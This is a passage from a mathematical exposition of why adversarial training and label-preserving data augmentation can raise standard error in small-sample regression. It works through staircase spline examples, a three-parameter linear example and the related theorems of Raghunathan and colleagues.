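For a fixed input $\tilde x$, the loss $(\Phi(\tilde x)^{\mathsf T}\theta-y)^2$ is the square of an expression that is linear in $\theta$ apart from a constant, so it is convex. That leaves the maximum over the three members of $B(x_i)$. Gu (2016) gives the short proof in *Lecture 9*, from a course on optimisation. Call the three losses $\ell_1,\ell_2,\ell_3$ and their maximum $M$, and take any two parameter settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ and a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For each $j$,

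$$\ell_j(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta') \le \alpha\,\ell_j(\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_j(\theta') \le \alpha M(\theta)+(1-\alpha)M(\theta').$$

The first step uses the convexity of $\ell_j$, and the second uses the fact that no loss exceeds the maximum. Since the bound holds for all three losses, it holds for the largest of them, so $M$ is convex. Summing over the training examples and adding the quadratic penalty preserves convexity. The lecture slides *Convex functions* extend this result to infinitely many functions, which covers perturbation sets that are whole intervals.

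Raghunathan and colleagues solved the robust problem with CVXPY, a software package for convex optimisation. Because the problem is convex, the solver can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum. The adversary's best perturbation is also found exactly, since there are only three points to compare. For $\lambda>0$, both objectives have a single minimiser as soon as the training inputs come from two different stairs, because the penalty determines everything except a straight line, which the data then determine. If the robust fit has a higher standard error, the cause must therefore be the objective itself.

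This argument works for any model that is linear in its parameters and has a convex loss. For example, *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) contains a proof that the robust error of linear regression is convex when the adversary may move the input a limited distance in any direction. With the 0–1 loss, however, the robust training error of a linear classifier is discontinuous and non-convex, so in practice one replaces that loss with a convex substitute (*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, 2020). Squared-loss regression needs no substitute because its loss is already convex.

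### What the simulations found

With $m=1$ and $n=40$, nearly all the training inputs are anchors, most of them on the lower stairs. Standard training fits them with a straight line, which is also nearly right on the stairs with no training data. The robust fit has to be level around each anchor in the sample, so it becomes a staircase over the range the data cover and is badly wrong elsewhere.

As $n$ grows, the gap in standard error shrinks and then changes sign. At $n=25{,}000$, the training set contains every anchor, and the robust fit is close to the true staircase. The standard fit's error is also low, but higher than the robust fit's.

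The reversal happens because robust training gets the correct answer at all three points of a stair from a single example, while standard training learns about a perturbed point only by drawing it or by inferring it from neighbouring points. Suppose there are ten stairs and $\delta=0.01$. About 480 examples are enough for a 95% chance of seeing every stair at least once, but a particular perturbed point on one of the upper stairs turns up only about once in 21,000 draws. Over the wide range between these two sample sizes, the robust objective supplies correct information that the standard objective lacks.

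The curvature of the fits is consistent with this account. The robust fit has the larger norm at every sample size. The norm of the standard fit starts low and rises once the sample contains enough perturbed inputs to pull the fit away from the line and towards the staircase. Robust training still gives lower robust error than standard training at every sample size in these simulations, on both training and test data.

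For each estimator and sample size, Raghunathan and colleagues search a grid of values of $\lambda$ and keep the one with the lowest standard error on test data. Practitioners couldn't tune a model this way, because it uses the test answers, but it gives both methods the best penalty on the grid. The gap therefore doesn't come from a penalty that happened to suit one method, although the range of the grid matters for a reason shown in the worked example below.

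The damage comes from having to fit perturbed points, even when they are not chosen to be difficult. Data augmentation, which adds randomly chosen members of $B(x_i)$ with the label $y_i$, causes a similar loss of accuracy on small samples. In 2020 Raghunathan and colleagues repeated the experiment with one random draw from the perturbation set for each training example. They used the minimum-norm interpolant instead of a penalised fit and averaged over 25 random training sets at each of a range of sample sizes from 22 to 1,000. Augmentation again raised the standard error, but the increase shrank as the sample grew.

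### A staircase with ten stairs

The size of the effect is easiest to see in a noiseless version that can be solved by hand. The stairs are numbered 0 to 9, with probability 0.19 for each of the lower five and 0.01 for each of the upper five. With probability 0.01, an input is shifted upward from its anchor by an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and $\varepsilon=0.4$. The correct answer is the anchor, so the perturbation set of any input on stair $i$ is the interval from $i$ to $i+0.4$. Suppose the training set contains only the anchors 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each method picks the curve with the least curvature among those that bring its own training loss to zero.

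The standard fit is the line $f(t)=t$. It is exactly right at all ten anchors, including the five that are not in the training sample. If an input is shifted by $u$, the squared error is $u^2$, which averages $0.4^2/3\approx 0.053$. Only one input in a hundred is shifted, so the standard error is about 0.0005.

The robust fit has to equal 0 from 0 to 0.4, 1 from 1 to 1.4, and so on up to 4 from 4 to 4.4. Between two levels it must climb one unit over a distance of 0.6 and be horizontal at both ends, which costs a curvature penalty of at least $12/0.6^3\approx 56$ per step. Beyond 4.4 there are no data, and the cheapest way to continue a curve that is already horizontal is to keep it horizontal. The fit therefore answers 4 on every upper stair, and its standard error is

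$$0.01\times(1+4+9+16+25) = 0.55,$$

about a thousand times that of the line. On the lower stairs it makes no error at all. The whole loss falls on the 5% of inputs from stairs that are missing from the training set, where the true function keeps climbing and the robust fit does not.

In this example robust training even fails at its own goal. The robust fit is constant on each perturbation set, so its robust error is also 0.55. An adversary can push the line's prediction off by at most 0.4, which gives the standard fit a robust error of only 0.16. If the upper stairs are rarer, the result is a genuine trade-off:

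| | Standard fit | Robust fit |
|---|---|---|
| Upper stairs with probability 0.01 each: standard error | 0.0005 | 0.55 |
| Upper stairs with probability 0.01 each: robust error | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Upper stairs with probability 0.001 each: standard error | 0.0005 | 0.055 |
| Upper stairs with probability 0.001 each: robust error | 0.16 | 0.055 |

The simulations resemble the lower half of the table, since robust training had the lower robust error in all of them.

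Adding a single correctly labelled point can raise the error as much as adding a whole set of intervals. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same five anchors as training data, with ten stairs and perturbed points halfway between the integers, and added one correctly labelled point at a time. Adding another anchor changes nothing, because it already lies on the line. Adding 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5 raises the error sharply, and points near the edge of the data raise it most. For example, the correct answer at 4.5 is 4, and the smoothest curve through $(4,4)$ and $(4.5,4)$ that also fits the other anchors is still rising when it reaches 4, so it overshoots and comes back down. Its slope is about $-0.18$ where the data end, and it predicts roughly 3.2 on stair 9. With upper stairs of probability 0.01 each, this curve has a higher error than one that levels off.

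The worked example also shows how much depends on the penalty. The figure of 0.55 belongs to a robust fit with zero training loss, which corresponds to a vanishingly small $\lambda$. A very large $\lambda$ makes bending so expensive that the robust fit becomes a straight line as well. For a line $a+bt$ with $b\ge 0$, the worst-case loss on stair $i$ is

$$\Big(\big|a+\tfrac{b\varepsilon}{2}+(b-1)i\big|+\tfrac{b\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^2,$$

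and on the anchors 0 to 4 the best choice is $b=1$ and $a=-\varepsilon/2$. This line has the right slope but runs 0.2 too low at the anchors, since it has to split the difference between the two ends of each interval. Its standard error is about 0.04. That is far better than 0.55, though still some 75 times the error of the standard fit.

In the original 2019 version, the perturbations on both sides balance each other, so the best robust line for the same noise-free data is $f(t)=t$. A large enough penalty would then make the robust fit almost identical to the standard one and remove practically the whole gap, but the fit would lose all the robustness that the training was supposed to provide. Raghunathan and colleagues report that the effect for $m=1$ doesn't depend on label noise. Without noise, however, the effect can only occur if the penalty is weak enough to let the robust fit follow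 the perturbation sets. Noise makes the gap harder to remove, because the worst-case loss then favours a line that is too shallow. The fits they selected had higher norms and lower robust training errors, so they were evidently not straight lines.

The weakly penalised fit is more relevant to the comparison with neural networks. The adversarially trained network in the CIFAR-10 table classifies all of its perturbed training images correctly, so it has also fitted the perturbation sets almost exactly.

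### The same staircase without the slope

Setting $m=0$ makes the true function the horizontal line $f^\star(x)=0$ and leaves the inputs, perturbation sets, splines and both estimators unchanged. If fitting whole perturbation sets were harmful in itself, robust training should still do worse in this control.

In the simulations with $m=0$, the robust estimator had lower standard error at every sample size, and its advantage shrank as the data grew. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute this to noise averaging out. A standard fit on a small sample is nearly a straight line, but noise in the labels gives it the wrong slope, and the resulting error grows with distance from the data. Robust training discourages any slope because it requires the same prediction across each perturbation set.

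Suppose the only training points are at anchors 0 and 1, with noisy labels of $-0.1$ and $0.1$. The line through them rises by 0.2 per stair and predicts 1.7 on stair 9, where the true value is 0, so its squared error there is 2.89. A fit that has to stay level across the intervals of the worked example levels off at 0.1, so its squared error on stair 9 is 0.01.

A fit that levels off beyond the data is therefore accurate there when the true function is flat, but not when it climbs. Without noise, robust training loses its advantage at $m=0$ because both methods find the horizontal line immediately. The flat and climbing cases together suggest that robust training helps when invariance makes the fitted function simpler, and hurts on small samples when invariance makes it more complicated.

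### A proof for longer staircases

The 2019 paper showed the finite-sample gap by simulation. In 2020 Raghunathan and colleagues proved it for a variant that generalises the worked example. In this variant, the perturbations go upward only, the learner may choose any cubic spline, there is no noise, and the robust fit must equal the correct answer on the whole interval $[i, i+\varepsilon]$ for every stair $i$ in the training set. Most of the probability is on the lower half of the staircase, and the stairs in the upper half have a total probability of $\gamma=c/s$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of stairs. Under these conditions, the standard error of the robust fit divided by that of the standard fit grows at least in proportion to $s^2$, while the error of the standard fit goes to zero (Theorem 3).

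The first half of the proof bounds the robust fit's error from below. A sample of $n$ points misses the upper half of the staircase with probability $(1-\gamma)^n$. This stays above a fixed positive number, because $\gamma$ shrinks at the same rate as $n$ grows. When it happens, the robust fit levels off at stair $s/2-1$ or lower, and its standard error is at least

$$\sum_{k=1}^{s/2} k^2\cdot\frac{\gamma}{s/2} = \frac{\gamma\,(s+1)(s+2)}{12}.$$

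The published proof simplifies this sum to $\gamma(s+1)^2/6$, which is nearly twice the correct value on long staircases, but the slip doesn't affect the order of growth. Since $\gamma=c/s$, the error grows in proportion to $s$. The upper stairs become rarer as the staircase gets longer, but the fit's squared error on them grows faster.

The following table shows this calculation for $c=\tfrac12$, with the number of training examples equal to the number of stairs. The first row uses the same probabilities as the worked example.

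| Stairs and examples | Least error if the upper half is missing | Chance that it is missing | Resulting lower bound on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 60% | 0.33 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 61% | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 61% | 25 |

The second half of the proof shows that the standard fit's error is small. The theorem sets the probability of a shifted input, $\delta$, to roughly $s^{-8}$, so almost every training set consists only of anchors. The standard fit is then the line, which errs only on shifted inputs, so its error is of order $\delta$. With probability of order $s^{-7}$, the training set contains a shifted input, which can bend the fit. Even then, the squared error of a cubic curve over $s$ stairs is at most of order $s^6$, so these samples add at most order $1/s$ to the average error. Dividing the robust fit's error, of order $s$, by the standard fit's, of order $1/s$, gives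 the factor of $s^2$.

The theorem is consistent with both methods converging to the true staircase. Convergence concerns a fixed staircase and a growing sample, whereas here the staircase grows with the sample, and robust training continues to do worse than standard training. The choice of $\delta$ is extreme, though. With ten stairs, it makes the probability of a shifted input one in a hundred million, so ignoring perturbations barely hurts the standard fit.

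### How far a constructed example reaches

The staircase is a counterexample to the idea that correctly labelled perturbations can only help, but it does not show how often robust training does harm. In some other convex problems with small samples, it does none.

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) studies linear regression with more parameters than examples, where an adversary can move each input by a limited distance in any direction. If that distance is below a threshold computable from the data, the minimum-norm interpolant minimises the worst-case training loss. The norm here is the dual of the one that limits the adversary, so for Euclidean perturbations it is also Euclidean. A learner that already prefers interpolants with a small dual norm would therefore reach the same predictor with or without adversarial training. On the staircase, by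 contrast, the robust objective and the inductive bias favour different curves, because the curve with the least curvature through the anchors changes within every perturbation set.

Augmentation reliably helps in some settings. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) considers transformations, such as rotations, that leave the data distribution unchanged, so that a rotated example is as likely as the original. Averaging over these transformations reduces an estimator's variance and lowers its mean squared error. The perturbations in the staircase problem preserve the correct answer but not the distribution, since anchors are common and perturbed points are rare. If the three points of each perturbation set were equally likely ($\delta=\tfrac23$), exchanging them would leave the distribution unchanged. Standard training would then often encounter perturbed inputs and would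 also have to fit a staircase.

Mirror images of photographs nearly meet the stronger condition, since a mirrored photograph of a cat is about as likely to occur as the original. Adversarially perturbed images are more like the rare points beside the anchors, because cameras rarely produce such perturbations.

The effect also occurs without splines or extrapolation beyond the edge of the data. Raghunathan and colleagues gave another example, using linear predictors on three-dimensional inputs, where the learner picks the interpolant with the smallest sum of absolute weights. In one version, the possible inputs are $x_1=(1.5,\,1,\,0)$, $x_2=(0,\,1,\,1.5)$ and $x_3=(1.5,\,0,\,1)$, the true weights are $(1,1,1)$, and the correct output is always 2.5. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are perturbations of each other. If the training set contains only $x_1$, the standard fit puts a weight of $\tfrac53$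 on the first coordinate and zero on the others, which gives the correct output for $x_3$ but not for $x_2$. When $x_2$ is added with its correct label, the interpolant with the smallest sum puts all its weight on the second coordinate, which $x_1$ and $x_2$ share. Its weights are $(0,\,2.5,\,0)$, so its output is correct for $x_2$ but 0 for $x_3$. If $x_3$ has a probability of 9% and $x_2$ of 1%, the standard error rises from 0.06 to 0.56.

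In both examples, the true function is more complex than the standard fit, by the learner's own measure. For minimum-norm linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that augmentation can raise the standard error by a large amount only if the squared norm of the true parameters exceeds that of the standard fit by a sufficient margin. It is hard to say whether this condition holds for photographs, since nobody knows the norm of the true function for classifying cats and dogs, or which norm a neural network's training effectively minimises.

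A real classifier could lose some standard accuracy because its sample is small and some for reasons that more data would not remove. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified versions of the networks behind language models, which learn to classify points from examples in their input. In all but the simplest case, adversarial training leaves their standard error a fixed amount above that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, however much data there is.

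Squared error makes the gap in the staircase problem look larger than it would in a comparable classification problem. If we round the predictions in the worked example to the nearest integer, the line is right on every input, because no shift exceeds 0.4, and the robust fit is right on the 95% that come from the lower stairs. A thousandfold difference in squared error becomes an accuracy gap of five percentage points, which is closer to the gap on CIFAR-10. The similarity is a coincidence of the chosen probabilities, but the example shows that a classifier could lose several points of accuracy by failing only on rare kinds of input that its training set missed.

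## Why fitting correctly labelled extra points can raise the error

On the staircase, robust training did worse with a small sample even though every perturbed point had the correct label. In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues looked for the general cause in linear regression without noise, where a short formula gives the exact change in standard error.

An input is now a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, and its correct answer is $x^{\mathsf T}\theta^\star$. Perturbations preserve the label, so the true parameter $\theta^\star$ has zero standard error and zero robust error. The training set is too small to determine $\theta^\star$, and training returns the minimum-norm interpolant, which is the smallest parameter vector that fits every training example exactly. In linear regression, each step of gradient descent adds a combination of training inputs to the parameters. If the parameters start at zero,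 they never gain a component perpendicular to all of those inputs, so gradient descent finds the minimum-norm interpolant without an explicit penalty. This makes the interpolant a natural choice, and *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies it for the same reason.

The comparison is between two such interpolants. The standard fit interpolates only the training data, while the augmented fit also interpolates extra points with correct labels. Robust training with zero training loss is an augmented fit whose extra points are the points in the perturbation sets of the training inputs.

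### An example with three parameters

Let $\theta^\star=(1,0,1)$, and let the training set contain the single input $(0,0,1)$, whose label is 1. The adversary may add $c(1,1,-1)$ to an input, for any $c$ between $-1$ and $1$. This never changes the correct label, because $\theta^\star\cdot(1,1,-1)=1+0-1=0$. For example, $c=1$ turns the training input into $(1,1,0)$, which also has label 1. Test inputs have mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates, with variance 1 along the first axis and 10 along the second.

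The standard fit must satisfy $\theta_3=1$ and sets the other weights to zero, which gives $(0,0,1)$. Its only error is in the first weight, which should be 1, so its squared error at $x$ is $x_1^2$ and its standard error is 1.

The augmented fit must also satisfy $\theta_1+\theta_2=1$. The true parameter puts this whole sum on the first coordinate, but an equal split has the smallest norm, so the fit is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$. The first weight is now only half as wrong as before. The second weight, which was exactly right, is now wrong by ½, and inputs vary much more along that axis. The standard error is

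$$\tfrac14\times 1+\tfrac14\times 10=2.75.$$

The augmented fit makes the same prediction throughout each perturbation set, since $\tfrac12+\tfrac12-1=0$, so its robust error equals its standard error of 2.75. An adversary can change the standard fit's prediction by up to 1. If the inputs are normally distributed, the standard fit's robust error is the average of $(|x_1|+1)^2$, which is about 3.6. Robust training lowers the robust error from about 3.6 to 2.75 but raises the standard error from 1 to 2.75.

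The size of the perturbations does not affect the augmented fit. An adversary limited to a thousandth of $(1,1,-1)$ would impose the same equation on the parameters. With perturbations that small, the standard fit would have lower robust error as well as lower standard error.

The extra point's direction strongly affects the error. Each point in the following table has the correct label 1 and replaces $(1,1,0)$ as the only extra point.

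| Extra point | First two fitted weights | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0.2, 0) | (0.96, 0.19) | 0.37 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.75 |
| (1, 3, 0) | (0.1, 0.3) | 1.71 |
| (1, 10, 0) | (0.01, 0.10) | 1.08 |

The extra point lowers the error as long as its second coordinate is below about 0.35.

The same calculation works for any true weights and variances. Let the first two true weights be $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and let the variances be $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The standard fit's error is $\lambda_1\theta_1^2+\lambda_2\theta_2^2$. Fitting $(1,1,0)$ sets both weights to $(\theta_1+\theta_2)/2$, so each is wrong by half the difference between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and the error becomes $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2/4$. Four times the increase is

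$$(\theta_1+\theta_2)\,\big[\lambda_2(\theta_1-3\theta_2)-\lambda_1(3\theta_1-\theta_2)\big].$$

If $\theta_1+\theta_2$ is positive, the extra point therefore raises the standard error exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1-3\theta_2)>\lambda_1(3\theta_1-\theta_2).$$

Raghunathan and colleagues give this condition without mentioning that it depends on the sign of $\theta_1+\theta_2$. If the sum is negative, the inequality reverses. If it is zero, the standard fit already predicts the extra point correctly, so adding the point changes nothing. For $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0$, the condition reduces to $\lambda_2>3\lambda_1$. When both weights are positive and neither is more than three times the other, fitting $(1,1,0)$ doesn't raise the error, whatever the variances are.

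### The exact change in standard error

In general, the standard error of a parameter $\theta$ is

$$L_{\text{std}}(\theta)=(\theta-\theta^\star)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^\star),\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb E[xx^{\mathsf T}].$$

For inputs with mean zero, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the inputs are uncorrelated, and its eigenvalues are the variances in those directions. An error in $\theta$ matters in proportion to the input variance along its direction.

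The null space of a set of inputs consists of the directions perpendicular to all of them. Data without noise determine $\theta^\star$ completely outside the null space and say nothing about it inside, where the minimum-norm interpolant is zero. Let $\Pi^\perp_{\text{std}}$ be the projection onto the null space of the training inputs and $\Pi^\perp_{\text{aug}}$ the projection onto the null space of the training inputs and extra points together. The parts of $\theta^\star$ that the two fits lack are then

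$$\theta^\star-\hat\theta_{\text{std}}=\Pi^\perp_{\text{std}}\theta^\star,\qquad \theta^\star-\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}=\Pi^\perp_{\text{aug}}\theta^\star.$$

Call the second of these $w$. Extra points can only shrink the null space, so the part that the standard fit lacks consists of $w$ and a perpendicular remainder $v=\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}-\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$, which the extra points supply. The standard fit's error is therefore $(v+w)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma(v+w)$, and the augmented fit's error is $w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma w$. Subtracting gives Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper:

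$$L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}})-L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}})=v^{\mathsf T}\Sigma v+2\,w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma v.$$

The term $v^{\mathsf T}\Sigma v$ is the benefit of learning $v$ and is never negative, but the cross term $2w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma v$ can have either sign. The cross term is twice the average of $(x^{\mathsf T}w)(x^{\mathsf T}v)$, the product of the contributions that the two missing parts would make to the answer. If these contributions tend to have opposite signs, they partly cancel in the standard fit's errors. Once the learner has added $v$, the error from missing $w$ is no longer offset, so the total error can rise.

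In the example, $v=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ contributes $(x_1+x_2)/2$ to the answer, and $w=(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,0)$ contributes $(x_1-x_2)/2$. The standard fit is missing both contributions, so the large $x_2$ terms cancel in its error and only $x_1$ remains. The augmented fit is missing only the contribution from $w$, so its error is $(x_1-x_2)/2$, where the $x_2$ term no longer cancels. The benefit is 2.75 and the cross term is $-4.5$, so the error rises by 1.75.

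However, the distance between the fitted and true parameters always shrinks. Because $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular, $\|v+w\|^2=\|v\|^2+\|w\|^2$ by Pythagoras' theorem, so the squared distance falls by $\|v\|^2$. In the example, the squared distance drops from 1 to ½ while the standard error nearly triples.

In *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measure error by the distance between the fitted and true parameters. They study ridge regression, which adds a penalty on $\|\theta\|^2$ to the squared loss. They prove that augmenting the data with a label-preserving transformation reduces this distance if the transformation yields a point partly outside the span of the training inputs and the label noise is small enough. Their proof adds only the part of the point outside the span, and they note that adding the whole point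 does not always help. Their theorem is compatible with that of Raghunathan and colleagues because the distance to the true parameter determines the standard error only when inputs vary equally in all directions.

Label noise creates another risk, which Theorem 1 does not cover. In practice, a perturbed point inherits the original example's label, including any error in it. Wu and colleagues point out that this can increase the variance of the fit.

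### When extra points are safe

Theorem 1 gives three conditions under which extra points cannot raise the standard error. Each makes the cross term zero.

If the variance is the same in all directions, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Then $w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma v$ is the same multiple of $w^{\mathsf T}v$, which is zero because $w$ and $v$ are perpendicular.

If the training inputs and extra points together span the whole space, $w$ is zero and the augmented fit is exactly $\theta^\star$. The example needs only one more training input for this. Robust training already has the equations $\theta_3=1$ and $\theta_1+\theta_2=1$, and almost any second input supplies the third. Standard training with the same two inputs has only two equations. If the second input comes from a normal distribution with the variances above, the standard fit's error averages about 1.6. This is higher than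 its error of 1 with a single example, so an ordinary new example can raise the error just as a perturbed one can. Robust training is therefore worse than standard training with one example but fits perfectly with two.

The remaining condition applies to a single extra point and requires the part of it outside the span of the training inputs to be an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. Then $v$, which points in the same direction, is also an eigenvector, and again $w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma v=0$. Corollary 1 in the main text of the 2020 paper requires only that the extra point itself be an eigenvector, which is not enough. For example, let $\theta^\star=(3,1,-1)$, let the coordinates be uncorrelated with variances 1, 10 and 1, and let the training input be $(1,1,1)$ with label 3. The extra point $(1,0,0)$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ and also has label 3. The standard fit is $(1,1,1)$, with an error of 8,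 and the augmented fit is $(3,0,0)$, with an error of 11. The paper's appendix states and proves the correct version.

Under these conditions, the extra point does not raise the error for any $\theta^\star$. But if the new direction mixes eigenvectors with different eigenvalues, the extra point raises the error for some $\theta^\star$. Equal variances are therefore the only case in which the input distribution alone guarantees that an extra point will not raise the error.

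Moderate differences in variance are also harmless for some $\theta^\star$. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that no single extra point can raise the error if the part of $\theta^\star$ that the standard fit lacks is an eigenvector and the largest variance is at most twice the smallest. In the three-parameter example, the missing part is $(1,0,0)$, which is an eigenvector, so no single extra point could raise the error if all three variances lay between 1 and 2. The point $(1,1,0)$ raises the error only when the second variance exceeds 3.

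### How complex the true function must be

Proposition 1 of the 2020 paper makes precise how complex, as measured by its norm, the true function must be for extra points to do great harm. For given training inputs, extra points and $\Sigma$, there is a constant $\gamma>0$ such that

$$L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}})-L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}})>c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \|\theta^\star\|^2-\|\hat\theta_{\text{std}}\|^2>\gamma c.$$

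Raghunathan and colleagues prove this by finding the smallest $\theta^\star$ that produces a given increase, but a shorter argument also works. The increase is at most the augmented fit's error, $w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma w$, which is at most $\lambda_{\max}\|w\|^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. In turn, $\|w\|^2$ is at most $\|v+w\|^2$, which equals $\|\theta^\star\|^2-\|\hat\theta_{\text{std}}\|^2$. The proposition therefore holds with $\gamma=1/\lambda_{\max}$.

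This requirement is weak because the true parameter also fits the training data, so its norm can never be smaller than that of the minimum-norm interpolant. The difference between the squared norms measures how much of $\theta^\star$ the training data leave undetermined. This difference must be large for the augmented fit to have a large error, but the same is true for the standard fit. A complex true function is necessary for serious harm but far from sufficient. For instance, when $\theta^\star=(1,1,2)$, the standard fit misses more of the true parameter than in the original example, yet adding $(1,1,0)$ with its label of 2 recovers the true parameter exactly.

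### Local detail and global shape

Theorem 1 also covers the cubic splines of the staircase problem, because a spline's height at any input is linear in its parameters. The learner minimises the curvature penalty $\theta^{\mathsf T}\Omega\theta$ instead of $\|\theta\|^2$, but using $\Omega^{1/2}\theta$ as the parameter and $\Omega^{-1/2}\Phi(x)$ as the input turns one problem into the other. This requires a positive penalty for every curve, but straight lines have no curvature and so have zero penalty. Adding a tiny penalty on lines fixes this and barely changes the fits.

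Raghunathan and colleagues computed the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ in these coordinates for inputs spread evenly over the stairs and their perturbed points. The eigenvectors are waves along the staircase. Low-frequency waves, which describe the global shape of a curve, have large eigenvalues, and high-frequency waves, which describe local detail, have small ones.

This is because the new norm measures curvature. A wave $A\sin(\omega t)$ has a mean squared second derivative of $A^2\omega^4/2$ and a mean squared height of $A^2/2$. Among waves with the same curvature penalty, the mean squared height is therefore proportional to $1/\omega^4$. A wave that completes a cycle every stair adds about a ten-thousandth as much squared error as an equally penalised wave that completes a cycle every ten stairs.

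In the three-parameter example, the first axis corresponds to local detail and the second to global shape. A straight line through the anchors has the right global shape and lacks only the local steps of the staircase, just as the standard fit $(0,0,1)$ lacks only a weight on the first axis. A perturbed point close to the training data has both a local and a global component, like $(1,1,0)$, so fitting it changes the smoothest curve both locally and globally. The local change is an improvement but has little effect on the standard error, while the global change is a mistake that can affect every stair.

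In the ten-stair experiment, Raghunathan and colleagues added one correctly labelled point to the anchors 0 to 4, and the results show how large this mistake can be. The following values come from solving for the smoothest curve in each case, with a probability of 0.01 for each of the upper five stairs. Adding another anchor has no effect because $v=0$.

| Extra point | Slope beyond the data | Prediction on stair 9 | Standard error due to the upper stairs |
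|---|---|---|---|
| any anchor | 1.00 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 8.8 | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 1.15 | 9.7 | 0.01 |
| 2.5 | 0.45 | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| 3.5 | 2.57 | 16.9 | 1.36 |
| 4.5 | −0.18 | 3.2 | 0.74 |

Each perturbed point corrects the line by half a unit at one place. The correct answer at 3.5 is 3, so the curve has to dip there and then climb from 3 to 4 within half a stair. It is still climbing steeply where the data end, so it predicts almost 17 on stair 9. If the added point is at 0.5 instead, the four anchors from 1 to 4 bring the curve back to the line, and its predictions on the upper stairs barely change.

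All of these curves are improvements by the measure the learner uses, which is total curvature. Pythagoras' theorem also applies to curvature, so adding each perturbed point reduces the total curvature of the difference between the fitted curve and the staircase.

### A mismatch between the norm and the inputs

Without noise, fitting extra correctly labelled points can reduce a minimum-norm interpolant's standard accuracy only if the norm and the input distribution weight directions differently. In the example, a unit of weight adds the same amount to the norm on either of the first two axes, but an error of one unit adds ten times as much to the standard error on the second axis as on the first. Minimising the norm therefore does not steer errors away from the axis where they raise the standard error most.

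If a learner minimised $\theta^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\theta$, fitting correctly labelled extra points would not raise its standard error for any input distribution, because a change of coordinates would make all the input variances equal. Given both points in the example, it would choose $(\tfrac{10}{11},\tfrac1{11},1)$, with a standard error of only 0.09. The learner would need to know $\Sigma$, which can be estimated from unlabelled inputs.

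However, a matching norm guarantees only that extra points will not raise the error. If the variances in the example were 10 and 1 instead of 1 and 10, the standard fit would have an error of 10. Adding $(1,1,0)$ would lower it to 9.1 under the matching norm, but to 2.75 under the ordinary norm, which happens to suit this $\theta^\star$ better.

Other ways of enforcing a correct invariance can have the same effect. Khani and Liang consider a spurious feature, one that is correlated with the correct answer but doesn't determine it, such as the background of a photograph. In their simplest example, the answer is $y=2z_1+2z_2$ and the spurious feature is $s=z_1+\alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z=(1,0)$, $s=1$ and $y=2$. Without the spurious feature, the minimum-norm fit is $2z_1$. With it, the fit is $z_1+s$, which equals $2z_1+\alpha z_2$. If $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4, removing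 the feature raises the error, even though the remaining features completely determine the answer. Khani and Liang also found that average accuracy fell when they removed spurious features from neural networks that classified celebrity photographs and from ones that detected toxic comments.

None of this limits what other methods could achieve with the same labels, because a lower bound would have to cover every possible estimator. A learner that has the label of $(1,1,0)$ can ignore it and keep the standard fit's error of 1, and the matching norm shows that a perfectly invariant fit can do much better.

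Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove a lower bound on the robust error of every method that fits noisy training labels exactly or almost exactly, in the worst case over all sufficiently smooth true functions. The bound shows that fitting this closely can make robust error much higher than it has to be. But the additional error in the bound comes entirely from label noise, which the example does not have. They also cite an earlier result that fitting the labels exactly does not slow the best possible rate at which standard error falls as the sample grows. Their bound therefore gives no reason to think that the loss of standard accuracy in the example is unavoidable.

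How a method uses the extra points can also matter. In *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) compare treating augmented points as additional training data in linear regression with penalising differences between the predictions for a point and for its altered version. They show that the penalty uses the data more efficiently. The penalty would not help in the three-parameter example, though. For a learner that fits the training label exactly, requiring equal predictions at $(0,0,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$ is the same as requiring the label 1 at both, so only a different norm changes the result.

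The choice of regulariser also determines whether ordinary extra examples can raise the error. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) studies linear regression with noisy labels. Without regularisation, the test error can rise as the sample grows, peaking where the model can only just fit the data. This happens even when the inputs vary equally in all directions, so the cause is noise rather than the mismatch described above. For normally distributed inputs of this kind, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the expected error of ridge regression with the best penalty weight never rises with more data. When the variances differ, they obtain the same guarantee with a regulariser that depends on $\Sigma$. They also construct a problem with a different input distribution and uneven noise, where more data raises the error even with the best ridge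 penalty.

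## How the gap changes with sample size and perturbation size

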